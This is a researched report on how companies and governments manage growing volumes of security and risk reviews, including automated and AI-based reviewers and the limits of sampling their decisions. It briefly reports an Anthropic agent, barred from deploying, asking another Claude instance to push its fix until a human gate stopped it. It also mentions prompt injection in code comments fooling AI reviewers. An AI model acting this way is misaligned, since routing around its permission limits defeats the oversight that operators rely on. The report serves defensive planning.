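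### Microsoft's reviews before release

Microsoft carries out so many reviews that it has to sort them. From July 2025 to June 2026 it completed nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews, or about ten every working day. Over the same period it handled more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", over 30% of which concerned agents or related forms of autonomy. The Sensitive Uses team has processed just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in that one year.

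A use counts as sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

These criteria go well beyond security. In its review of Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' symptoms and medical records, Microsoft worried about answers without a credible source and about users who leave out an important detail, problems that can arise without an attacker. A CISO's staff might be able to run the process, but they would need clinicians to judge the answers, and Microsoft used more than 250 clinicians.

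The review of Copilot Cowork is closer to the refund agent case. Cowork sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, and it qualified as a Sensitive Use because it is an agent. Microsoft's reviewers and its AI Red Team identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy among the main risks. The product team then ran tests designed for Cowork and made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

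One of Cowork's protections wouldn't work for the retailer's refund agent. Cowork has only the permissions of the employee using it, so it can't fetch a file that the employee couldn't open. The refund agent takes requests from strangers who have no permissions in the retailer's systems, so its reviewer has no existing permissions to go by when deciding what a stranger's email should be able to trigger.

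It is less clear who decides whether a system launches. The Office of Responsible AI gives guidance, the product and assessment teams confirm that they have handled the risks, and in one published case the assessment teams examined the results at every release checkpoint. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' applications settle some decisions in advance by forbidding uses in its "restricted" categories. But in its account of its release process, Microsoft names no single person who approves a launch and doesn't say how many launches a review stopped or delayed. The 2,500 reviews could therefore include many binding decisions or mostly advice.

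### The Authorization to Operate

In the US government, a designated "authorizing official" decides whether a federal agency can put an information system into use. The agency must first get an Authorization to Operate (ATO) from that official, who accepts the remaining risk for the agency and can later withdraw the authorisation.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the review process works in the military, explains its legal basis. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to run security programmes that follow NIST's standards, and NIST's Risk Management Framework sets out the steps. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a January memo from the White House budget director, made each agency's head ultimately responsible for the security of whatever software and hardware the agency allows on its network.

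An ATO covers a combination of people, processes and technology that serves a particular purpose. If a federal agency used the retailer's agent to refund park fees, another office would need a separate ATO to use the same code for tax refunds. The same reasoning applies to the reviewer's findings above, where the danger came from how one company identified its customers. Approvals accumulate because each new use needs its own ATO.

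Nobody knows how long an ATO typically takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates vary widely because people use different start and end points. Without a baseline, nobody can say precisely how much time any reform has saved.

Carroll's evidence of harmful delay comes from documents and practitioners' testimony. A former intelligence officer believed that software problems had contributed to civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for authorisation. One person's account can't establish how often this happens, but any strict review that can delay a risky system can also delay repairs to it. The retailer should let its engineers reduce the refund agent's permissions or patch a flaw immediately, and have the reviewer check the change afterwards.

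Agencies have tried to save work by reusing one another's approvals, an arrangement called reciprocity. For cloud services, they do this mainly through FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people mistook a "FedRAMP authorization" for a risk acceptance on behalf of the entire government. The programme now calls it a "certification" to prevent this confusion.

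The FedRAMP (2026) rules in force since July still require an agency to complete its own authorisation to operate (ATO) for any system that uses a certified service. However, the agency can't demand additional security evidence from the supplier unless its head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. An agency should also not authorise a service with the entry-level certification, Class A, for more than 12 months unless the supplier is seeking a higher class. The agency therefore reuses the evidence about the service but decides for itself whether to use the service in its system. A company with many AI agents on one platform could divide its reviews in the same way.

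FedRAMP is also trying to automate the evidence it reviews. Its new process, 20x, replaces long written descriptions of a supplier's security with measured outcomes called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under the older process in June 2027. It has abolished the plans in which suppliers promised to fix known weaknesses, because suppliers mostly used them to leave those weaknesses unfixed for a long time. Suppliers now publish a list of the weaknesses they have accepted, which describes the situation more accurately.

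*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to earn Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, under the full new rules. Seven services had Class A certification. Others, including ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 more products had begun the process. The first Class A certification came more than 17 months after 20x was announced, but that time was spent building the process, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a supplier can now get through it.

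The Pentagon announced its own replacement for the Risk Management Framework in September 2025. It criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual processes, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The new framework's ten tenets include automation, continuous monitoring and reciprocity, according to ExecutiveGov. Nearly a year later, Carroll still considered the ATO a major operational obstacle. She argues that reformers have barely touched the first half of the military process, in which a newcomer must find out which official can approve the system and what that official will require.

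Carroll would have agencies publish those requirements. Once a system met the critical ones, continuous attacks by AI red teams would replace the checklist of remaining controls. She would also have an approval from one part of the military apply throughout the military by default, except for systems such as nuclear command. But she rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to skip compliance work before authorisation, arguing that a financial penalty can't undo the damage if an unassessed system exposes sensitive data.

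## Why manual review falls behind

Carroll found no baseline for how long a military authorisation takes, but we can see from simple arithmetic why a review team slows down well before it reaches its limit. Suppose the retailer now builds many AI systems and employs four security reviewers. Each review takes one reviewer two days on average, so the team can finish ten a week.

### The arithmetic of a queue

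In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from request to decision, in weeks, is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in reviews per week. For a team with a capacity of ten, this gives:

| Requests a week | Average time to a decision | Systems waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a week |

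If a team can review 10 systems a week and requests rise from 8 to 9.5 a week, demand grows by less than a fifth but the average time per request quadruples. Requests arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save the spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one. If five extra requests arrive at once, the team clears them in two and a half weeks at the lower level of demand, when it has room for two more reviews a week, but needs ten weeks at the higher level, when it has room for one more every two weeks. At 12 requests a week the team never catches up, and after a year 104 systems are waiting.

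The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the team works like one fast reviewer who takes requests in order, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the rates hold steady long enough to produce an average.

Real teams' numbers will differ. If the four reviewers each work alone on a separate system, the averages in the table rise by about one working day. If every review takes the same time, the wait before a review starts halves. A rush of launches before Christmas lengthens that wait. But a team could run at full capacity without delays only if requests arrived and reviews finished on a perfectly regular schedule.

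Hiring helps a lot at first. With 9.5 requests a week, a fifth reviewer would cut the average turnaround from about two weeks to about three days. The retailer would then need to keep hiring as demand grew, including demand for repeat reviews. If it had 100 agents and each gained a new tool every quarter, repeat reviews alone would come to nearly eight a week.

A second piece of arithmetic, Amdahl's law, describes the limit on how much a company gains from building faster. It originally concerned computers that split a job among processors. If a share *s* of the total time doesn't speed up and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*) times faster. If review takes a fifth of delivery time, building ten times faster makes delivery only about 3.6 times faster. Even if building took no time, delivery would be only five times faster.

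That limit assumes that reviews take no longer than before, but faster teams also submit more systems for review. Suppose sixteen product teams each spend two weeks building a system, then start the next one while they wait half a week for approval. Together they submit eight systems a week. If AI tools cut the building time to about 1.7 weeks, the teams submit 9.5 systems a week and the average wait rises to two weeks. The company finishes more systems, but each takes about 3.7 weeks from start to approval, up from 2.5.

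Anthropic expects something similar in its own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

In practice, every backlog eventually stops growing because reviewers start to skim, managers exempt some of the work, or teams stop submitting it. The best evidence of skimming and exemptions comes from ordinary code review.

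### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally checks before the author merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

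The researchers used a "difference-in-differences" design to separate the effect of AI from other changes. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If an adopter's output rose by 30% while the colleagues' output rose by 10%, for example, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly 20 percentage points. The design is "staggered" because developers adopted AI at different times. The estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted the tools.

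The comparison is fair only if adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues' without adoption. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave smaller, less certain effects, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Actual output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

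Whatever part of that increase AI caused, the reviewers had to deal with all of it. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
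| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests approved silently, meaning without a written comment, hardly changed. But there were so many more pull requests that the median reviewer's monthly silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have found twice as much time for careful reading.

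These review figures are before-and-after counts. The difference-in-differences estimates apply to developers' output, so they can't show how much AI contributed to the change in review. The figures also reflect management's decision, late in the period, to start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Waiting times changed largely as the queue model predicts. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, He and colleagues found that 90% were finished within about 63 hours before volume rose sharply. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped the slow queue for human review. The company therefore kept up without its reviewers getting faster.

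To see whether the lighter review did harm, He and colleagues looked at bug fixes and at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's own share did not rise after adopting AI. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) than to open a new feature. Both measures should have worsened if the missing human reviews would have caught many serious bugs, so these results weaken the claim that lighter review did harm.

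Neither measure captures outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, so they don't rule out either problem. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, in which case the company replaced human review without showing that review was unnecessary. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and He and colleagues regard its output gains as an upper bound for the industry.

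### How far code review stands in for security review

Code review and security review both depend on a person understanding something that AI now helps other people produce faster. But a code reviewer mostly checks one change, while the refund agent's reviewer had to notice that two harmless-looking permissions together allowed an account takeover. Code review also has purposes besides finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance. Some of the comments that disappeared may have taught new colleagues but had little bearing on safety.

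Security review could fall behind sooner than code review did. The software company was able to add 50% more reviewers because most developers can check a colleague's code. The retailer can't turn its web developers into security reviewers as quickly. But most pull requests change an existing product, so security reviews won't necessarily triple when pull requests do. He and colleagues didn't count security reviews or new systems, but the software company's repositories roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, from about 500 to over 1,000, which may mean it was also creating new components quickly.

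The reassuring results on reverts carry over least well to security. Flat revert rates are decent evidence about ordinary bugs but very weak evidence about security flaws, which are less likely to be noticed and undone. If a change breaks the checkout page, customers complain and an engineer reverts it within hours. A missing permission check causes no trouble for honest users, so nobody has a reason to revert it. Meta's support assistant, for example, handed out verification codes for about seven weeks before the company disabled it.

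### Human review in open AI projects

One company's experience under an aggressive target might be unusual. Bodkin and colleagues examined a broader sample of 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. A merged pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

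Based on Bodkin and colleagues' counts, the human review rate fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Almost all of the fall comes from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which the researchers call "fleet operators". Fleet operators' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, and people reviewed about half of their work in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026. For everybody else, the review rate was about 77% in both periods.

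Even the fall among fleet operators depends on the method of averaging. The figures above are pooled, so every pull request counts equally. Suppose one repository has two core developers and merges 900 pull requests, of which people review 10%, while another has 18 core developers and merges 100, of which people review 80%. The pooled review rate is 17%. Contributor weighting instead weights each repository's rate by its number of core developers, which gives 73%.

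When weighted by contributor, the review rate for fleet operators barely changed, from 43% in March 2024 to 44% in June 2026, though the margins of error are wide. Weighting also removes the gap between AI-assisted work and other work. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 71% for pull requests with traces of AI use and 79% for other people's, but the weighted rates were both about 78%.

A CISO needs the pooled rate to know how much unreviewed code is entering the company's products, because attackers can exploit flaws in that code however many developers worked on the repository. The weighted rate shows whether a typical team has stopped checking its work. In these projects, a lot more code went unreviewed, but most teams kept up their review habits.

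The reviews themselves may have become less thorough. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests without traces of AI use, and to 36% for those with them. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but most of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Their figures, excluding the fleet operators, imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026. The per-line rate overstates the loss of attention if AI tools simply write wordier code, but if the extra lines add functionality, reviewers are examining it less closely.

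In another collection of public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which was about 14%. Developers seem to have become more careful about merging agents' code.

Much of that checking was not independent. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the agent for the code examined it. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's work or less depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The retailer would face the same problem if it let the refund agent's own team approve it, since people who ask for a feature are badly placed to notice that they shouldn't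 have it.

### Teams that stop asking

Markovic describes AWS interviews with executives that suggest slow approval itself keeps some systems from reaching reviewers. Several of the organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes on projects that take days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for permission.

The result is shadow AI, the AI tools that people in an organisation use without the knowledge or approval of those who govern them. One executive put its scale at ten times that of "shadow IT", the unapproved software and services that companies have struggled with for years. Boston University's chief information officer, Chris Sedore, estimated that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, partly through systems the university provides and partly by "going rogue".

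These are executives' impressions, and AWS has a commercial interest in faster approval because it sells the computing that AI projects use. The interviews show that some teams avoid review, but not how many do or how long a delay they will tolerate. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) takes its figure from a survey in which 91% of executives reported having such policies. That figure measures what executives believe rather than how many hidden tools are in use, and people can ignore a policy for reasons other than delay. Some may also have no process to avoid. A survey for AWS found that more than half of European businesses use AI but only 24% have a documented approach to using it responsibly.

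A month's wait for review adds 40% to a ten-week project but triples the length of a two-week one, so teams with short projects have the most reason to skip the queue. Short projects aren't necessarily safe. A competent team could, for example, connect a model to the retailer's refund tool in two weeks.

Teams that avoid review also make the queue look better. Suppose the retailer's teams build 12 systems a week that need review, and the reviewers can handle 10. If the teams behind three of them stop asking, nine requests arrive and the average decision takes a week. The CISO's monthly report shows a respectable turnaround while a quarter of new AI systems go live without a review. Those systems are also missing from the inventory, so the retailer won't know to apply new rules to them.

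The retailer therefore needs to measure how many systems were never submitted for review, as well as how long submitted systems wait. It could compare its inventory with the AI services that appear in its network logs, software invoices and expense claims. If the payment service also blocks unreviewed agents, no team can secretly automate refunds, but an employee can still paste customer records into a chatbot on a personal phone. To discourage that, the retailer needs an approved tool that is quicker to get than the unapproved one. This is part of the appeal of paved roads, which are supported platforms with secure defaults built in.

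### Amazon's extra approvals

After a serious failure, organizations are tempted to add more manual approvals, even if reviewers are already short of time. For example, in December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, had an outage in one region. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied a Financial Times report that AI was the cause. Amazon said it then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which serve customers.

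A second dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

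In a public statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest that Amazon tightened its controls more broadly. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail business. Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, such as ordering and payments. Engineers changing those systems reportedly needed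 extra approvals and documentation, and had to pass automated reliability checks. The documents are compatible with the denial, because a rule about critical systems can apply whether or not anyone used AI.

If Amazon did choose between the two rules, it chose the more practical one. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, AI had written about 90% of the software company's pull requests. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes at that company would have covered nearly all the work of its junior and mid-level engineers. The senior engineers would have faced the same volume of changes as the other reviewers, and probably given the same silent approvals. A list of 335 systems limits the extra work to places where a mistake would do serious damage, and the 90-day limit means someone must decide whether the approvals are worth keeping.

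The reports date from the start of the programme, so they can't show whether the extra approvals prevented any outages. Code approval might not have stopped the engineer who followed the wiki's advice. Amazon said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, which is a reason to limit the damage in software as well. The retailer could require a second approver for changes to its payment service, where the refund limits are, and leave changes to the agent's greeting to the automatic tests.

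## Review by rules and by AI, with people checking samples

Automatic tests are enough for a new greeting because approving one takes no judgement. A company with too many reviews can also automate some of its reviewers' decisions, either by writing them as fixed rules or by having an AI model make them, and ask people to check a sample of the results.

### Turning repeated answers into rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. For example, the refund agent's reviewer found that its look-up tool returned the whole customer record. The retailer could turn that finding into three questions for every look-up tool:

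1. Can the tool change anything? If so, a reviewer examines it.
2. Does it return any field outside an approved list, such as the order's date, price and refunds so far? If so, the software rejects it and lists the extra fields.
3. Does code outside the model confirm whose account the request concerns? If not, the software rejects the tool. Otherwise it approves it.

Software can answer these questions from the tool's code and settings in seconds, so the team doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

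AWS did this on a large scale, according to Schaal's *What Looking at 14,000 Security Reviews a Year Taught Me* (2026). Schaal led application security for some of AWS's services when AWS as a whole was handling 14,000 security reviews a year. In 2023 its developers began using AI tools, and the number of reviews jumped. Each security engineer was the expert on particular services, so a change to a service had to wait until its expert was free. Promotions lengthened the wait, because senior engineers were responsible for more services. AWS tried more reviewers, tighter processes and better triage, but the queue kept coming back.

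Schaal's colleagues then sent a portion of all reviews to one team, which looked for questions that AWS had already answered. When the team found one, it documented every edge case until it could write the decision as a tree of yes-or-no questions. It tried the logic in a browser and then in a command-line tool. The software started checking changes automatically only after its answers had matched people's decisions across hundreds of reviews.

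By October, average review time over the previous six weeks had fallen by more than 30%, beating AWS's target of 25% by the end of the year. Schaal adds that the same checks saved about 1,480 days a year for penetration testers, who attack systems to find their flaws. He equates this to roughly four engineers, but that assumes each works 365 days a year. At 230 working days each, it is more than six. None of this automation used AI, and Schaal believes that it removed more work than any model AWS deployed later.

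Schaal now works for Pixee, a security vendor, and advises most companies to buy the foundations of such a system rather than build them. AWS's *Configure constructs with CDK Blueprints* documents the default settings he describes but contains none of his figures. He repeated the 30% figure in a September talk, *Too Big to Review* (2026), but that is not independent confirmation. He also gives no error rate, so his account is evidence about reviewers' time but not about security.

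If each of the retailer's reviews took 30% less time, its four reviewers could finish about 14.3 a week instead of ten. With 9.5 requests a week, the average time to a decision would fall from two weeks to about one working day. The team could also keep up with 12 requests a week, which was previously more than it could handle. But the retailer probably couldn't save as much as AWS. A question that arises in 1% of reviews would come up 140 times a year at AWS but only about six times at the retailer, which may be too few to justify writing and maintaining a rule.

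A rule can also match people's past decisions and still be wrong. Before the refund agent's review, every reviewer might have accepted a £100 limit that the agent could evade by splitting a refund. A rule built from those decisions would have matched them all and approved every later agent with the same flaw. The retailer could at least trace the mistake easily by searching its records for every system the rule had approved.

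### A model as the reviewer

Nobody had written a rule about agents that can both change a customer's email address and open the account that matches it. A model might still flag the danger, because it can analyze how an attacker could exploit an unfamiliar design, but it may give a different answer the next time. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* therefore recommends fixed rules for any condition that people can express as a rule, models for questions of context or intent, and human judgement for decisions about risk.

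Anthropic has gone further than most companies in using a model as a reviewer. Its deputy CISO, Clinton, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges.

Anthropic's security team began with a tool that reads a project's design document and compares it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The tool lists possible vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. The team later connected it to an index of company policies, past decisions and related systems, for context missing from the document. According to Clinton, this saved most of the application security team's time. Once the team trusted Claude's assessments, it let project teams approve their own launches if Claude rated the risk low enough.

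Code goes through another review, in which several AI agents examine each proposed change, each looking for a narrow kind of problem. An agent that reports a flaw must write a proof that the flaw is real. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic has worked out that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Because the checks would have missed the other two thirds, Anthropic has good reason to keep its other controls.

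These are the company's figures about its own product. The 54% counts comments, which could become more common because the code has got worse or because the agents raise smaller points. Requiring a proof makes trivial or false comments less likely, but it doesn't help catch flaws that no agent reports. Clinton's example of the software company Intercom comes closer to measuring outcomes. Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. That is encouraging about reliability, but downtime doesn't measure security flaws such as a missing permission check, which causes none.

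Anthropic still uses people in the review process. Some of its codebases always require human approval. A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, in which a person approves its comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once it starts approving changes alone, people re-examine a sample of its approvals, with more attention to the riskier ones.

Using a model only to help human reviewers may not shorten the queue. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August. Of those asked about AI's effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because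 the busiest reviewers are the most likely to seek help. The survey can't establish cause, but its results fit the explanation that changes still have to wait for a person to approve them, even when reviewers have better tools.

An AI reviewer also needs limits on what it can do. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and can draft a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another instance of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must take into account the other agents it can reach. If the retailer's AI reviewer could message an agent with the power to merge code, it would in effect have that power too. The episode is also a reason to put an AI reviewer back into shadow mode after each model upgrade, because the retailer's trust in it came from watching an older model.

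### Mistakes that two models share

Clinton prefers several specialised agents to one general reviewer, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". AWS, however, warns that two sessions of the same model can have the same blind spots. It advises companies not to let an agent review code it wrote, says that even using a separate session may not be enough, and recommends a different model for review where practical.

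Specialised instructions probably help, because an agent that looks only for permission errors won't get distracted by style. But they can't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks. Neither Clinton nor AWS offers measurements, though invented numbers can show how much depends on who is right.

Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws and each of two AI reviewers misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 flaws the first one missed, and ten get through. Now suppose both reviewers share a blind spot that covers 60 of the flaws. Each still misses 100, so they look as good as before when tested separately, but about 62 flaws get through. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help.

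The problem is worse when the same model wrote the code. A model usually avoids writing flaws it can detect, so the ones left in its code are disproportionately those it can't detect. If the retailer tests its AI reviewer on flaws that people planted, it may overestimate how many of the model's own flaws the reviewer will catch.

Attackers can exploit shared weaknesses. A prompt injection hidden in a code comment reaches every agent that reads the file, and wording that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on another. Agents that consult the same index can also all repeat its errors, much as Amazon's AI tool passed on bad advice from an outdated wiki.

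The retailer could test for shared mistakes by planting 200 known flaws, some taken from past AI-written code, and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, about two flaws should get past both. If 12 do, the second reviewer adds much less protection than it appears to. Replacing it with a different company's model might help, though models trained on similar data could share some weaknesses. Where a fixed rule is possible, it is a safer addition, because hidden instructions have no effect on a program that compares a list of fields.

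### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta's reviews cover privacy and harm to users as well as security. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) revealed internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve updates to Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but the product team usually decides whether to request a human review.

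Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Allyn and Bond note that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He thought Meta could automate more but expected quality to suffer if it automated too much.

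Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, object to using a model at all. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), they argue that a model trained on Meta's past decisions will copy the company's past threshold for approval, including approvals that led to harm. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, sees learning from past reviews as an advantage. In CyberScoop's *How Amazon Web Services uses AI to be a security ‘force multiplier’* (2025), he explains that models trained on earlier security reviews pass on senior engineers' knowledge to junior ones. The value of copying past reviews depends on their quality, so a company should correct its old decisions before training a model on them.

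Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also claim that AI can't identify new risks because it only replicates patterns. This is wrong for software flaws, since Claude has found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code, as Clinton reports. Their claim is more plausible for social harms. Predicting how teenagers will use a new feature requires knowledge of teenagers, which a model that is good at finding bugs may lack.

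Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents show Meta considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He described a system that applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and sends anything it flags or doesn't cover to a person. As he describes it, much of the system resembles AWS's decision trees.

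By March 2026, Meta was publicly describing a larger role for AI in its risk reviews. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does the first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. He put the volume at tens of thousands of reviews a year and described manual processes as the fallback. He reported "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for them.

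Both accounts leave Krieger's objection partly unanswered. If a team wrongly writes that its feature doesn't use location data, even a perfect rule or model will reach the wrong decision. Protti's system also scans product proposals and looks for gaps in code, which should catch some false answers. The retailer could take its facts from the payment service and the agent's actual permissions, and use a questionnaire only for what software can't look up.

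Double-checking automated decisions also takes people. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 on the grounds that technology could handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported number at more than 100. The people who used to make such decisions are the best able to recognise a bad automated one, but the cuts don't prove that Meta's reviews got worse.

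### What a sample can show

Meta audits its automated decisions and Anthropic samples its automated approvals, but neither Protti nor Clinton says how large the sample is or how many mistakes people found. Without both numbers, an outsider can't tell how much reassurance the checks provide.

Suppose an automated reviewer approves 10,000 changes a year, and security engineers check a random 300 and find no bad approvals. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the approvals are bad, but that could still mean about 100 bad approvals a year. The limit is 1% because, if the true share of bad approvals is *p*, the chance of picking 300 good ones is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a clean sample is three divided by the sample size.

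| Approvals re-examined, out of 10,000 | Bad approvals that a clean sample still allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 290 |
| 300 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | About 28 |
| 2,600 | About 10 |

After a clean sample, the true number of bad approvals may be zero rather than 100. But if the company can't tolerate more than ten, its engineers have to re-examine about a quarter of all approvals to be confident that there are no more than that.

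The calculation assumes that the engineers recognise every bad approval in the sample. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 allows for about 200 bad approvals instead of 100. People who check a long series of good approvals may well start to skim, as the code reviewers studied by He and colleagues seem to have done. The retailer can measure how many bad approvals its engineers catch by adding known ones to the sample without telling them which they are.

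Sampling suits companies that make many decisions. The retailer gets 12 requests a week, so it makes only about 620 decisions a year. If software approved all of them and engineers re-examined one in ten, finding no mistakes in that sample would still be consistent with about 27 bad approvals across the year. The retailer would learn more by reviewing every system that can move money and sampling the rest.

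A larger company can also take more of its sample from the approvals that matter most. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 changes affect payments. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them, and 15 clean results would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. If the engineers instead took half of their sample from the payment changes, 150 clean results would bring that limit below 2%. The limit for the other 9,500 changes would double to about 2%, because fewer of them would be checked.

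Checking a sample shows how often the reviewer makes mistakes but not how much harm they do. One approved change that allows an account takeover could do more harm than a hundred missing log entries, and it may do so before anyone checks it. And if attackers discover a kind of change that the AI reviewer always approves, they will submit more changes like it, and the error rate from last quarter's sample will no longer apply.

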